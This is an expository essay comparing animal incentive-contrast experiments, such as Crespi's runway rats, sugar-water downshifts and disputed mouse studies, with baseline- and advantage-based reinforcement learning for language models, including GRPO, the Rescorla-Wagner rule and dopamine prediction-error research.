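# Incentive contrast and advantage-based training: what animals' responses to changed rewards suggest about trained policies

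## How reward is compared with expectation, in animals and in machine training

Incentive contrast is the effect that an animal's experience of one reward has on its response to another. Psychologists have studied it since the 1920s, mostly in rats, by letting an animal get used to one amount or kind of food and then changing it. Advantage-based training is a group of machine learning methods, now common in work on language models, that score what a model does and adjust the model according to how far each score is above or below a baseline. In both cases, the effect of a reward depends on its size and also on what the learner had come to expect, or on a number that serves as an expectation.

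A runway experiment gives the animal case. Lerma-Cabrera, Arévalo-Romero and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Reactivity to Incentive Downshift in Adult Rats Exposed to Binge-Like Ethanol*, trained 31 rats to run along a covered alley 120 centimetres long to a box with food in it. Some rats found twelve small pellets there and others found one, and over ten days the twelve-pellet rats became the faster runners. On the tenth day the experimenters put a single pellet in the box for every rat. The next day the rats that were used to twelve took longer to reach the food than the rats that had only ever had one. (The study was about alcohol, and about half the animals had received ethanol in adolescence, but this made no detectable difference to how they ran after the cut.)

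In machine training, suppose a language model answers the same question four times and a program scores the answers 5, 9, 9 and 9. The average is 8, so the answer that scored 5 is three points below average, and training makes the model less likely to answer that way again. If the other three answers had scored 1 each, the average would have been 2. The answer that scored 5 would then have been three points above average, and training would have made it more likely.

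### What a contrast experiment compares

Contrast experiments are designed to separate the effect of an animal's earlier rewards from its ordinary sensitivity to the current one. Any animal that can tell twelve pellets from one should run harder for twelve, so a rat that slows down when its meal shrinks may only be responding to the smaller meal.

Experiments on successive negative contrast test whether animals whose reward is cut then perform below animals that only ever had the small reward. In the pre-shift phase, one group gets a large reward and the other, the unshifted control, gets a small one. In the post-shift phase, both groups get the small one. In the version that laboratories use most with rats, the shifted animals drink a 32% sugar solution for five minutes a day over ten days and then a 4% solution for five more days, while the controls drink 4% throughout. The shifted rats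 show successive negative contrast if, after the change, they drink less of the 4% solution than the controls do.

*Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?* (Daniel, 2025) describes the outcomes that fall short of a contrast effect. An animal might respond only to the size of the present reward, so its behaviour drops straight to the control group's level and stays there. Or the large reward might have strengthened a habit that the small reward weakens gradually, so the animal drifts down towards the control level or fails to adjust at all. The shifted group does not end up below the controls in any of these cases. Only a fall below them calls for a further explanation, because the two groups now face the same reward under the same conditions and differ only in their history.

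To show contrast, researchers must compare animals whose reward was reduced with controls that received the smaller reward all along. In one of the mouse experiments that Daniel reviews, Casaril and colleagues gave animals 12% sugar for seven daily sessions and then 2%. They reported contrast because the mice drank less after the change, but they never compared these mice with the controls. The plotted data suggest that the shifted mice actually drank more of the weak solution than the controls did. Researchers sometimes make a subtler statistical mistake, taking it as proof of contrast that the shifted group's behaviour changed more between phases than the control group's did. Only the shifted group's reward changed, so this difference would appear even if the animals had merely noticed the new reward. Daniel recommends analysing the post-shift phase by itself and publishing the pre-shift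 data as well, so that readers can rule out a difference that was there from the beginning.

Animals can serve as their own controls. Riemer, Thompson and Burman (2018), in *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality*, tested eighteen pet dogs twice each on four boards from which the dogs had to work pieces of food loose. In one condition the food was low in value in every trial, and in the other it was high in value for two trials and then low for the next two. After the drop, the dogs spent about as long at the boards and ate about as much as they did when the food had been low in value throughout, so those measures showed no contrast. But the dogs moved between boards more often than in the unshifted condition, which is a contrast effect. The same animals can therefore show contrast in one measure and not in another, which is a reason to be cautious about saying that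 a species or a machine has or lacks it.

A rat drinking sugar water meets the new reward at once, but a rat in a runway runs before it reaches the food. Its speed on the first trial after a cut still reflects the old meal, and it can slow down only from the next trial on. In Leo Crespi's classic runway experiment, the slowing was greatest about four to six trials after the cut. Running speed therefore measures what the animal anticipates. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that animals anticipate particular rewards to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who proposed in 1925 that learning consists partly in acquiring expectations of reward and that these expectations drive motivation. Tolman's laboratory began switching animals' food to test that proposal.

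Two related effects need their own controls. In successive positive contrast, animals whose reward has risen outperform animals that always had the large reward. In *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions*, a study of mice, animals that moved from 4% to 32% sugar licked in longer unbroken runs than mice that had drunk 32% throughout. Daniel has doubts about the statistics because the experimenters averaged each mouse's sessions in blocks of four, which hides some of the variation and makes a false positive more likely. In simultaneous contrast, an animal meets two rewards in the same period under different cues, such as a large meal in a black alley and a small one in a white alley, and responds to one reward differently from animals that meet only that reward.

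### How a score changes a model

Prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. For a rat that expected twelve pellets and found one, it is minus eleven. Its best-known use in psychology is in the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, where the error corrects the animal's expectation. A larger error produces a larger correction, and the animal learns nothing new from a reward it fully expected.

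The machine learners discussed here each have a policy, a rule that gives each action its probability in each situation. In a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is the answer, and the policy is a very large set of adjustable numbers. The reward is a number that may come from a program that checks whether a sum is right, or from a second model that estimates how people would rate the answer. Policy-gradient training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more probable.

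In the simplest version the policy holds one number for each action, a preference, and an action with a higher preference is more probable. After each attempt the learner applies a single line of arithmetic to the action it took:

**change in preference = step size × (reward − baseline)**

The step size is a small positive number that limits how far one result can move the policy. The baseline, called the reference reward in early work, is subtracted from the reward. With a step size of 0.1, a reward of 5 lowers the preference by 0.3 if the baseline is 8 and raises it by 0.3 if the baseline is 2. Fuller versions of the rule also make the change smaller for actions that were already likely, and move the preferences for all other actions in the opposite direction. A language model has no separate preference for each possible answer, so the adjustment spreads across its whole network.

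Only the differences between preferences affect the probabilities, so adding 1,000 to every preference would change none of them. A preference is therefore not an estimate of reward. The rule can also work without a baseline. With the baseline at zero, scores of 5 and 9 would each raise the preference for the answer that received them, but the 9 would raise it more, and over many attempts the better answer would still end up with the higher preference. A standard proof shows that the average update is the same with or without a baseline. A good baseline speeds up learning by reducing the scatter of individual updates around that average.

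The baseline can be a running average of past rewards, which is the arrangement most like a rat's experience, or a prediction that the machine learns to make. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the usual names for the parts of a learner of the second type, calling the learned policy the actor and the learned prediction of reward the critic. The actor chooses, and training judges the result against the critic's prediction.

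For large language models a critic is expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model of that name, points out that the critic is usually about as big as the policy itself and so adds heavily to the memory and computation that training requires. DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which has no critic. The model answers each question several times, and the baseline is the mean reward of that group of answers. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

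**advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation**

An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the policy's average result in that situation. According to *ExTra* (2026), a paper on training language models to explore, training reinforces answers with a positive advantage, suppresses those with a negative one, and hardly changes the policy where the advantage is near zero. The group mean estimates the policy's average from a handful of samples. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, a model tries a maths question four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. For the scores of 5, 9, 9 and 9, the standard deviation is about 1.73, so the poor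 answer gets roughly −1.73 and each good one +0.58.

Some versions leave an answer's own score out of its baseline. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this option alongside the mean of the whole group. Without its own score, the answer that scored 5 would have a baseline of 9 and fall short by four points instead of three. In a group of four, leaving the answer out multiplies every gap by four thirds, so the gaps keep their relative sizes and no answer moves from one side of the baseline to the other.

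*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that in GRPO, adding the same amount to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Scores of 105, 109, 109 and 109 would therefore train the model exactly as 5, 9, 9 and 9 do. If all four answers score 9, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect, much as a fully expected meal produces no prediction error.

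GRPO is less like the rat than it first appears, because the rat compares its reward with its own past, ten days of twelve pellets, while GRPO compares an answer with other answers that the same policy gave to the same question at the same stage of training. If an engineer cut the reward for every answer from 9 to 5 overnight, as the experimenters did with the rats' pellets, the group mean would also fall to 5, and the advantages would be zero both before and after the cut. A running average or a critic would take time to adjust, and until it did, ordinary answers would count as worse than expected. Methods that compare reward with expectation would therefore respond quite differently to the standard contrast experiment, depending on how they set the expectation. The rat also brings its expectation into the runway, whereas the group mean exists only in the training program, which computes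 it, uses it once and discards it without ever giving it to the policy as an input.

### The question, and three answers to it

Contrast in rats may be poor evidence about the dispositions that training leaves in a policy because it fades so soon, even if rats and policies turn out to learn from reward relative to expectation in the same way. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way that remains after training stops. People mostly use a language model after its training, when it receives no scores and its parameters stay fixed. Contrast, however, is a reaction to rewards that are still coming, and in the sugar-water experiments it usually wears off within three to five days.

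Research on animal and machine learning suggests three views of how much the two have in common. The first is that animals and machines share a learning rule based on prediction error, so experiments on one are a fair guide to the other. The second is that incentive contrast comes from motivation. A rat that expects twelve pellets and finds one slows down because it is frustrated or starts searching for the missing food, not because a learning rule has changed its habits. The third view concerns only machines, and holds that the baseline is a statistical aid that steadies training without affecting the final policy.

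## What animals do when a familiar reward changes

Two of the earliest experiments on changed rewards, both published in 1928, came from Tolman's laboratory in California. In one of them, Otto Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch while he put a piece of banana under one of two cups. He then briefly hid the cups behind a screen and, on some trials, swapped the banana for a lettuce leaf while they were hidden. When he removed the screen, the monkey picked the correct cup, saw the lettuce and often left it. It searched around and behind the cup, and sometimes shrieked at the people in the room. If the monkey had seen him put lettuce under the cup, it usually ate the leaf.

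Tinklepaugh tested only a few monkeys and mostly described their behavior instead of measuring it. His monkeys expected banana because they had just seen it, whereas in nearly all the later experiments the animals' expectations came from rewards they had received on previous days. An animal's expectation is therefore not always an average of the rewards it has received.

The other experiment, by M. H. Elliott, compared two groups of rats in a maze. One group ran for bran mash, which rats like very much, and the control group ran for sunflower seeds. The bran-mash rats were faster until the tenth day, when Elliott switched them to sunflower seeds, according to Ormrod's (2008) textbook account of Tolman's ideas. Dachowski and Brazier write in *Consummatory incentive contrast* that the switched rats then ran more slowly and made more errors than rats that had run for sunflower seeds from the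 start. The errors are harder to explain than the slower running, because the route had not changed and a worse meal seems unlikely to have made the rats forget it.

Elliott changed the kind of food, so some of the slowing might have come from unfamiliarity rather than disappointment. Rats are wary of new foods, and the switched rats were getting sunflower seeds in the maze for the first time, while the control rats had eaten them for nine days.

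Leo Crespi's 1942 experiment avoided most of this difficulty because he changed only the amount of food. His rats ran down a 20-foot runway to a box that held between 1 and 256 small pellets. He then switched rats from larger and smaller amounts to 16 pellets. The rats that had been getting 256 soon ran more slowly than he would have expected of rats on a steady 16, and the rats that had been getting one ran faster. Crespi called these the depression effect and the elation effect. Psychologists later adopted the more neutral names negative and positive contrast, which do not presume that the rat feels anything.

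Other laboratories easily reproduced the negative effect. Roberts and Pixley, in *The effect of chlorpromazine on the depression effect* (1965), called it "one of the most reliable phenomena in rat psychology". The elation effect was harder to reproduce.

### The dispute over positive contrast

The learning theorist Kenneth Spence argued in 1956 that Crespi had not shown positive contrast. Crespi had extrapolated the speeds of his control rats instead of measuring them over the same trials as the shifted rats. If rats on a steady 16 pellets were still getting faster when the extrapolation began, they might have run faster on the later trials than Crespi estimated, and the upshifted rats might only have caught up with them.

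If Crespi's control level was set too low, rats that sped up would seem to overshoot, and rats that slowed down would seem to undershoot by less than they really did. Correcting the error would therefore shrink or remove the positive contrast effect and enlarge the negative one. Later experiments with measured controls at first fit this pattern, finding negative contrast easily and positive contrast rarely. Literature reviews in 1968 found little support for positive contrast.

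Defenders of positive contrast replied that the usual experiment could not have detected it. A hungry rat that has always run for a large meal already runs about as fast as it can. A rat whose meal has just grown cannot run faster than that, even if the new meal is much better than it expected. Because of this ceiling effect, experimenters had to test for positive contrast in conditions where rats on the large reward ran well below their top speed.

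One way to produce positive contrast is to delay the reward. Rats run more slowly for delayed food, so rats moved to a larger reward can still run faster than the control group. Shanab, Sanders and Premack obtained positive contrast this way in a runway in 1969. In 1972 Mellgren gave rats either 2 or 22 pellets, always 20 seconds after they reached the end of the runway. When he moved rats from 2 pellets to 22, they ran faster than rats that had always received 22. Seybert and Mellgren also obtained positive contrast that year by using a longer runway. Raising the reward while an animal is still running slowly after an earlier cut may also help.

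A ceiling also appears in drinking. Flaherty, Becker and Checke (1983), in *Repeated successive contrast in consummatory behavior with repeated shifts in sucrose concentration*, alternated one group of rats daily between 32% and 4% sugar solutions and gave a control group 32% every day. The first three times the alternating rats returned to 32%, they licked more than the controls. The difference then disappeared because the controls, which had been licking more each day, had caught up, not because the alternating rats had stopped responding to the rise.

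By the early 1980s, experiments had shown positive contrast in both running and drinking, so the doubts of 1968 were no longer justified. The ceiling argument explains why many experiments failed to find positive contrast, but it doesn't establish that the effect is as strong as negative contrast, because experiments that could not have detected an effect are not evidence for or against it. The successful experiments needed a delay, a long runway or measurements from the first few days of drinking, while negative contrast appeared in an ordinary runway.

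### Two rewards in the same period

Crespi's rats got one amount of food and then another, but in a 1961 experiment Gordon Bower gave rats both a large and a small reward throughout. The rats ran in two alleys that they could tell apart, one with eight pellets at the end and the other with one. One control group got eight pellets in both alleys, and another got one pellet in both. The rats with mixed rewards ran more slowly to the single pellet than the rats that only ever got one, but they ran to the eight pellets about as fast as the rats that always got eight. This effect is called simultaneous contrast, and it again appeared only in the negative direction.

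Positive simultaneous contrast is rare in rats. In *Magnitude of reward in selective learning*, rats that ran for both 97-milligram and 20-milligram pellets ran more slowly than controls to the small pellet and faster than controls to the large one. They had not yet reached their final running speed, so they could still run faster for the large pellet. The result fits the ceiling argument, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case under favourable conditions.

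Bower's result is harder to explain by surprise than Crespi's. After a few days, a rat in the one-pellet alley has no reason to be surprised, because it can predict the reward from the alley's colour. If it forms a separate expectation for each alley, its prediction error there should shrink to nothing and it should run as fast as the one-pellet controls. Instead it keeps running more slowly. Either the rat's expectation in one alley depends partly on what it gets in the other, or the slowing comes from a comparison between rewards that does not require surprise.

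### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

DiLollo and Beez showed in 1966 that the more a rat's reward was cut, the further its performance fell below that of controls. Work by Mauricio Papini and Santiago Pellegrini in 2006 and 2007 suggests that the ratio of the new reward to the old matters more than the difference between them. Rats respond in much the same way to a fall from 32% sugar to 4% as to a fall from 16% to 2%, both of which leave one eighth of the original concentration. Measured as reward minus expectation in percentage points, the first fall is twice the size of the second. A theory that treats prediction error as a plain difference would therefore need an account of how the rat measures reward before it subtracts.

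Successive negative contrast usually passes. *Reward magnitude shifts* reviews work, including a second paper by Crespi from 1944, in which rats that had lost a large reward in a runway came to run like the small-reward controls after fairly few trials. But even when a rat looks fully recovered, the earlier reward can still affect how it responds to the next change. *Reward magnitude shifts* also reports an experiment with several stages of training. In the last stage, rats that had once had large rewards adjusted faster to the large reward than rats without that history. Differences in past reward also remain visible during extinction, when the experimenter stops giving food altogether.

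Simultaneous contrast often lasts as long as the animal keeps receiving both rewards, possibly because the animal keeps comparing them. The shifted rats in Crespi's experiment never received 256 pellets again, whereas Bower's rats found eight pellets in the other alley every day.

Results are less consistent when experimenters cut a reward, restore it and cut it again. In a 1967 runway study, Capaldi and Lynch found contrast after the first cut in the number of pellets but not after the second. Other researchers did find contrast after a second cut. McCain, Lobb and Newberry varied the percentage of trials on which the rat found food, and saw no contrast until the third cut. Goomas, who delayed every reward by 15 seconds, saw negative contrast on the first two cuts but not on the next four. Flaherty's group suspected that the outcome depends on the apparatus and on details of the schedule,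 and decided to study the question in only one setting, the drinking of sugar solutions.

The result there was much steadier. Some rats alternated daily between 32% and 4% for 19 days, which gave nine drops from 32% to 4%. At every drop they licked less than rats on a constant 4%, and the size of the gap did not change reliably from the first drop to the ninth. Other rats switched every two days and went through five drops. Their contrast was stronger on the first day of each weak solution than on the second, so they had begun to recover before the strong solution came back. The overall effect in this group was statistically marginal, and the groups were small, with twenty rats divided among four conditions.

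These results make it unlikely that the rats were only reacting to an unfamiliar taste, a possibility that Elliott's experiment left open, because the 4% solution was familiar by the ninth cut. If the rats had come to expect the average of the two solutions, about 18%, each weak day would have fallen short by 14 percentage points instead of 28, and contrast should have weakened as the days went by. Flaherty and colleagues concluded that five minutes with the strong solution every other day was enough to restore the expectation to its highest value. Nobody had a single rule that covered both this finding and other experiments they cite, in which rats do seem to average different past rewards and contrast depends on how far the new reward falls below that average.

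Because the rewards alternated daily, a rat that had learned the pattern could have predicted every weak day, and a perfectly predicted reward produces no prediction error. The experimenters did not test whether their rats had learned the pattern. If the rats had, contrast persisted without prediction error, as it seems to in Bower's alleys.

### The sugar-water procedure and the dispute over mice

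The drinking experiment with 32% and 4% sugar goes back to work by Vogel, Mikulka and Spear in 1968, and it has largely replaced the runway in research on the brain for practical reasons. Sessions are short enough to study drugs that wear off quickly. A sensor on the spout counts licks or times how long the rat spends drinking. Because rats recover gradually, the experimenter can measure how a treatment affects both the strength of their reaction and the speed of their recovery. In 2025 Hagen, Suárez and Papini used sugar solutions in this kind of research while switching on particular pathways between deep structures in the rat's brain.

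The procedure works less consistently than its reputation suggests. In one of Flaherty's experiments, eleven rats drank in an open arena a little over a metre across, where they could move around freely. After the first cut from 32% to 4% sucrose, the shifted rats did not drink reliably less than the controls. The experimenters attributed this to chance, because the same setup had produced large effects before. After the second cut, the shifted rats licked less but moved around and reared against the walls more, so an observer who recorded only movement would have seen only an increase in activity.

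The same change in reward can also affect a rat's drinking and running differently. When experimenters weaken the sugar solution at the end of a runway, rats drink less of it than controls but run to it no more slowly. Cutting the number of pellets does slow them. Psychologists have not agreed on an explanation. The difference means that findings about drinking don't necessarily apply to running, or vice versa.

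Neuroscientists would like to use the procedure with mice because they have better genetic tools for mice than for rats. A few laboratories have reported contrast in mice, but in a 2025 review Daniel disputes nearly all of their reports. The plainest fault is the missing comparison in the work of Casaril and colleagues, but other reports have different problems. Mustaca, Bentosela and Papini found in 2000 that downshifted mice drank less than controls, but the effect lasted for a single session. Because mice drink so little in five minutes, the researchers had to leave the bottles in the cage for one to three hours. In a study by Austen, Strickland and Sanderson, shifted and unshifted mice took the same number of licks and drank the same amount. They differed only in the length of their bursts of licking, and only for the first two minutes. Spangenberg and Wichman tested mice in a runway,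 with hazelnut cream as the preferred food. For two days after losing it, the mice kept running faster than the controls, which is the opposite of negative contrast.

Daniel then ran the rat procedure on 64 male mice and followed them for ten days after the change instead of the usual five. Some groups started on 16% sugar because mice in a pilot study had not responded well to 32%, and the weak solution was 4% or 2%. No downshifted group drank reliably less than its control group on any day. The only reliable differences were on the third and fourth days after the change, when downshifted mice drank more. Daniel also knows of at least three unpublished failed attempts in other laboratories, so the published record probably makes mice look more like rats than they are.

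This failure shows less if the mice did not experience the change as a loss. Before the change they drank about the same amount of every solution, though they learned to drink the two stronger ones faster. Many strains of mice drink most at about 10% sugar, and a mouse that finds 32% too sweet may not mind a move to 4% very much. Daniel acknowledges this difficulty. A starting solution strong enough to be missed may be too strong for mice to drink, and if the later solution is weak enough to disappoint them, the controls may drink so little that the shifted mice cannot drink less. Daniel also used a single strain and picked the mice up by their tails, and tail handling can make mice respond less to sugar. On the last three days, one downshifted group drank slightly less than its controls, and longer training might show whether that was the start of a late contrast effect or noise.

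If the difference between the species is real, Daniel's explanation is that mice need more energy for their size than rats. Giving up a declining food source too soon would harm a mouse more, so a mouse may do better to keep drinking for longer before it reacts. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it. The evidence supports only the claim that a method that produces contrast in rats does not reliably do so in mice. Nobody yet knows whether a better method would.

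In a different task, Naik and colleagues trained thirsty mice to shuttle between the two ends of a runway for water. They rewarded every visit at first, then cut the rewards for some of the mice to half of their visits and later a fifth. These mice ran faster and visited the water ports more often than mice that were still rewarded every time, and they were more aggressive afterwards. The task shows that mice react to losing an expected reward, but it does not test for contrast, because the control mice kept the richer reward.

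Animal welfare researchers have become interested in contrast because an animal in a poor state might react more strongly to a loss, so its reaction could serve as a measure of its welfare. In one study that Riemer and colleagues describe, rats from bare cages took longer to recover from a cut in reward than rats from furnished cages, but in another the bare-cage rats showed less contrast. Suchon, Weary and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *Effects of access to a well-resourced environment on dairy calf cognition*, trained 24 calves to walk to a bottle holding half a litre of milk, then cut the milk to a tenth of a litre for five days. Some calves had daily access to a larger pen with other calves, brushes and hay, and the rest did not. After the cut, both groups became slower to reach the bottle over each day's three trials, and neither housing nor the number of days since the cut had a detectable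 effect. Every calf went through the cut, so this experiment also had no unshifted control.

The best-controlled evidence from species other than rats is scattered. Experimenters have reported successive negative contrast in sheep, fallow deer, opossums, starlings, honey bees and bumble bees, usually with procedures quite unlike the ones used for rats, and some species do not show it at all.

### What a theory has to explain

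Crespi's rats changed their speed within a few trials. Clark Hull's 1943 theory, in which a larger reward simply built a stronger habit, could not explain such a quick change. Hull later treated reward size as a source of motivation separate from habit. Motivation can drop at once, which explains the quick change but not the undershoot.

The obvious explanation for the undershoot is that the rat compares the reward with what it expected. This would also explain recovery, because once the rat expects the smaller reward, the reward no longer falls short and the rat's behaviour returns to the control level. The explanation fits Crespi's single cut well. It fits less well with rats that react as strongly to the ninth cut as to the first, or that run slowly down an alley whose contents they already know. An explanation based on frustration would have to account for the same results, and also for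 why the frustration does not wear off.

Most experiments find that rises in reward affect performance less than falls do, and this difference is harder to interpret. If performance changed linearly with reward minus expectation, a rise would lift it above the controls' level by as much as an equal fall would lower it. Perhaps losses affect animals more than gains do, or perhaps rats already running near top speed cannot go much faster after a gain. Mellgren's experiments with delayed rewards show that a limit on speed accounts for at least some of the difference. Measuring how much would require a task in which animals have as much room to improve as to get worse.

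## The case for one learning rule: prediction error in animals

People who think animals and machines share a learning rule argue that an animal learns from the gap between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. Most of their evidence comes from classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a light predicts food or a shock. The food or shock arrives whatever the animal does, so experimenters can study what it comes to expect without having to explain how it chooses its actions.

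In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats to press a bar for food. While they were pressing, he played a noise followed by a brief shock to their feet, 16 times. Rats press less during a signal they fear, so the drop in pressing measures their fear. Kamin then turned on a light together with the noise and followed both with a shock, eight times. Control rats had only these eight trials. When he tested the light alone, the controls almost stopped pressing, but the rats that had already learned about the noise pressed almost as usual. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) gives scores of about 0.05 for the controls and 0.45 for the other group, on a scale where 0 means the rat stops completely and 0.5 means it presses at its normal rate.

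Both groups had received the light and the shock together eight times, so the number of pairings could not explain the difference. Psychologists call the effect blocking. Kamin proposed that the rats already expected a shock when they heard the noise, so the shock did not surprise them and they learned almost nothing about the light.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned this idea into arithmetic. Each signal, or cue, has an associative strength, V, which stands for how strongly the animal expects the reward when it meets that cue. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

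**ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)**

Here λ is the greatest strength the reward can support, and it is higher for a larger reward. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, which is the animal's total expectation. The prediction error is the difference, λ − ΣV. How much the animal learns from a given error depends on α, which reflects how noticeable the cue is, and β, which depends on the reward.

Suppose λ is 1 and αβ is 0.2 for both a light and a tone. An animal has seen the light followed by food many times, and the light's strength has reached 0.98. The experimenter now adds the tone. The prediction error is 1 − 0.98, or 0.02, so the tone gains only 0.004 on the first joint trial and has a strength of about 0.01 after eight. For an animal that has met neither cue before, the first error is 1, so the tone gains 0.2 on the first joint trial and has a strength of about 0.49 after eight.

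The rule also implies that a cue can lose strength on a trial that ends in reward. *Learning to predict*, a chapter of a neuroscience textbook, gives an example. An experimenter pairs a light with food until the light's strength is about 1, and separately does the same with a tone. When the two cues then appear together, the animal expects 2 but gets 1. The error is −1, and with the step size above, each cue drops to 0.8 on the first joint trial. Both cues keep losing strength until their strengths add up to 1. Rescorla found this effect, known as overexpectation, in 1970. Animals given the joint trials later responded less to each cue than animals that weren't, even though they had experienced more pairings of the cues with the outcome.

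Overexpectation closely parallels the case of the answer that scored 5 against a baseline of 8 and became less likely. In both cases, a positive reward has a negative effect because it is lower than the animal's expectation or the training program's baseline. But Rescorla's animals were learning what a cue predicts, whereas the language model was learning what to do.

*Learning to predict* also derives the rule from a general method for reducing errors. The method takes the squared difference between the reward and the prediction, then moves each strength a small step in the direction that reduces it. The result is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, apart from the separate symbols for cue and reward. Engineers often train a critic in much the same way, so the animal most resembles the critic so far, and any resemblance to the policy needs separate evidence.

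### Prediction from moment to moment

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event. It therefore has no place for the time at which the reward arrives, and it cannot explain why an animal responds to a cue that has only ever come before another cue and never before food. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule so that the learner updates its predictions from one moment to the next. Their method is called temporal-difference learning, and its error is

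**prediction error = reward + γ × value of the next moment − value of this moment**

The value of a moment is the total reward the learner expects from then on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters and the method becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

Suppose that γ is 1 and that a light comes on at unpredictable times, always two seconds before a drop of juice worth 1. At first every value is 0, and the juice produces an error of +1. After enough trials, the value is 1 from the moment the light comes on until the juice arrives. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error has moved to the light, which produces +1 because nothing predicted it and it raises the value from 0 to 1. If the juice fails to come, the error is −1 at the moment it was due.

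Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, found this pattern in recordings from single brain cells that release dopamine. Monkeys learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the cells fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing dropped below its resting rate at the time the juice should have arrived. Sutton and Barto had based their method on how animals behave, so it was a considerable success that the method also matched when cells in the midbrain fire.

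*Learning to predict* describes several later experiments that tested the match more closely. Bayer and Glimcher showed in 2005 that a dopamine cell's response to a reward depends on past rewards, with each earlier reward counting for less than the one after it. With a learning rate of 0.2, for example, the latest reward would have a weight of 0.2 in the expectation, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that about 0.13. A running average used as a baseline would weight past rewards in the same way. Eshel and colleagues found in 2015 that the cells' activity fitted reward minus expectation better than reward divided by expectation. This fits poorly with the contrast experiments, in which the size of the effect seems to depend on the ratio of the new reward to the old.

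Dopamine cells also respond less to a given reward when it follows a cue that has signalled a wide range of rewards. GRPO makes a similar adjustment when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores.

Blocking gave experimenters a way to test whether the dopamine signal causes learning. In 2001, Waelti and colleagues recorded dopamine cells while they added a new cue to one that already predicted reward. The cells hardly responded to the reward, and the animals learned little about the new cue. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine cells during this stage. The stimulation should imitate a positive prediction error, and the animals did learn about the added cue. Stimulation also partly prevented the decline in responding when the experimenters replaced a sugar reward with water, a change similar to the reward cuts in contrast experiments.

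### From predictions to actions

A prediction error could train behaviour as well as predictions. Schultz and his co-authors describe a rat in a maze that takes a wrong turn and discovers its mistake only many steps later, at a dead end. If the rat has learned how much food to expect from each position, its expectation falls as soon as it takes the turn, which produces a negative error. The rat can learn from that error to avoid the turn in future, even before it reaches the dead end. In this scheme the rat uses the same error to correct its prediction and to evaluate its action, as an actor-critic learner does.

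In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2001), Peter Dayan argued that this account was incomplete. He discussed an experiment in which Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to perform two actions in sequence for a food pellet. When the rats had eaten their fill, they performed the second action much less than hungry rats did, but the first just as often. They cut back on the first action only if they had previously eaten the pellets while full. The rats' appetite therefore affected the second action immediately, but affected the first only after they had learned that the pellets weren't worth having when they were full.

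Dayan proposed two systems to explain such results. One responds directly to how much the animal wants the reward and controls how vigorously it performs its habits. The other chooses between actions by their advantages:

**A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x)**

Q is the reward the animal can expect after taking action a in situation x, and V is the average reward it can expect there given how it usually behaves. Suppose pressing a lever brings food worth 1 nine times out of ten, and doing nothing brings no food. A rat that presses half the time can expect an average of 0.45, so pressing has an advantage of +0.45 and doing nothing has an advantage of −0.45. Once the rat presses every time, its average rises to 0.9, so the advantage of pressing falls to zero and the advantage of doing nothing falls to −0.9.

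In this model, the rat can keep pressing when the advantage is zero. Dayan suggested that a choice becomes a habit at this point, although the model did not yet include a mechanism for the change. A comparison with expectation could therefore help create a disposition that persists after the comparison disappears. If the same is true of a trained policy, its stable tendencies need not be sensitive to whether a result is better or worse than usual.

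Dayan pointed out that standard reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes policy gradients, explains which action an animal chooses but not how fast or forcefully it acts. Crespi's contrast experiments, however, measured how fast rats ran in a runway where they had only one useful thing to do. In Dayan's model, speed depends on the motivational system, not on the advantages.

Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, looked for the prediction errors that different learning rules require. A state-value error, which an actor-critic learner uses, compares what happens with what a person expected in that situation, whatever action they chose. An action-value error compares what happens with what they expected from the particular action. The two are hard to tell apart because good situations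 tend to offer good actions. The researchers therefore mixed trials in which participants chose between two arrows with trials in which one picture led to another without any choice. Both kinds of trial could lead to the same later pictures and then to money.

Brain scans of 35 participants showed signals matching state-value errors in the substantia nigra, a midbrain area rich in dopamine cells, and in the striatum, which receives dopamine. Signals matching action-value errors also appeared in the striatum. The model that best fitted people's choices used both kinds of error. This supports the idea that people learn partly as an actor-critic learner does, but it also suggests that they track the value of particular actions, which a pure actor-critic does not need to do. The scans measured blood oxygen, not dopamine, and could not show that either signal caused the learning. The researchers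 excluded four other participants because their choices took no account of the results.

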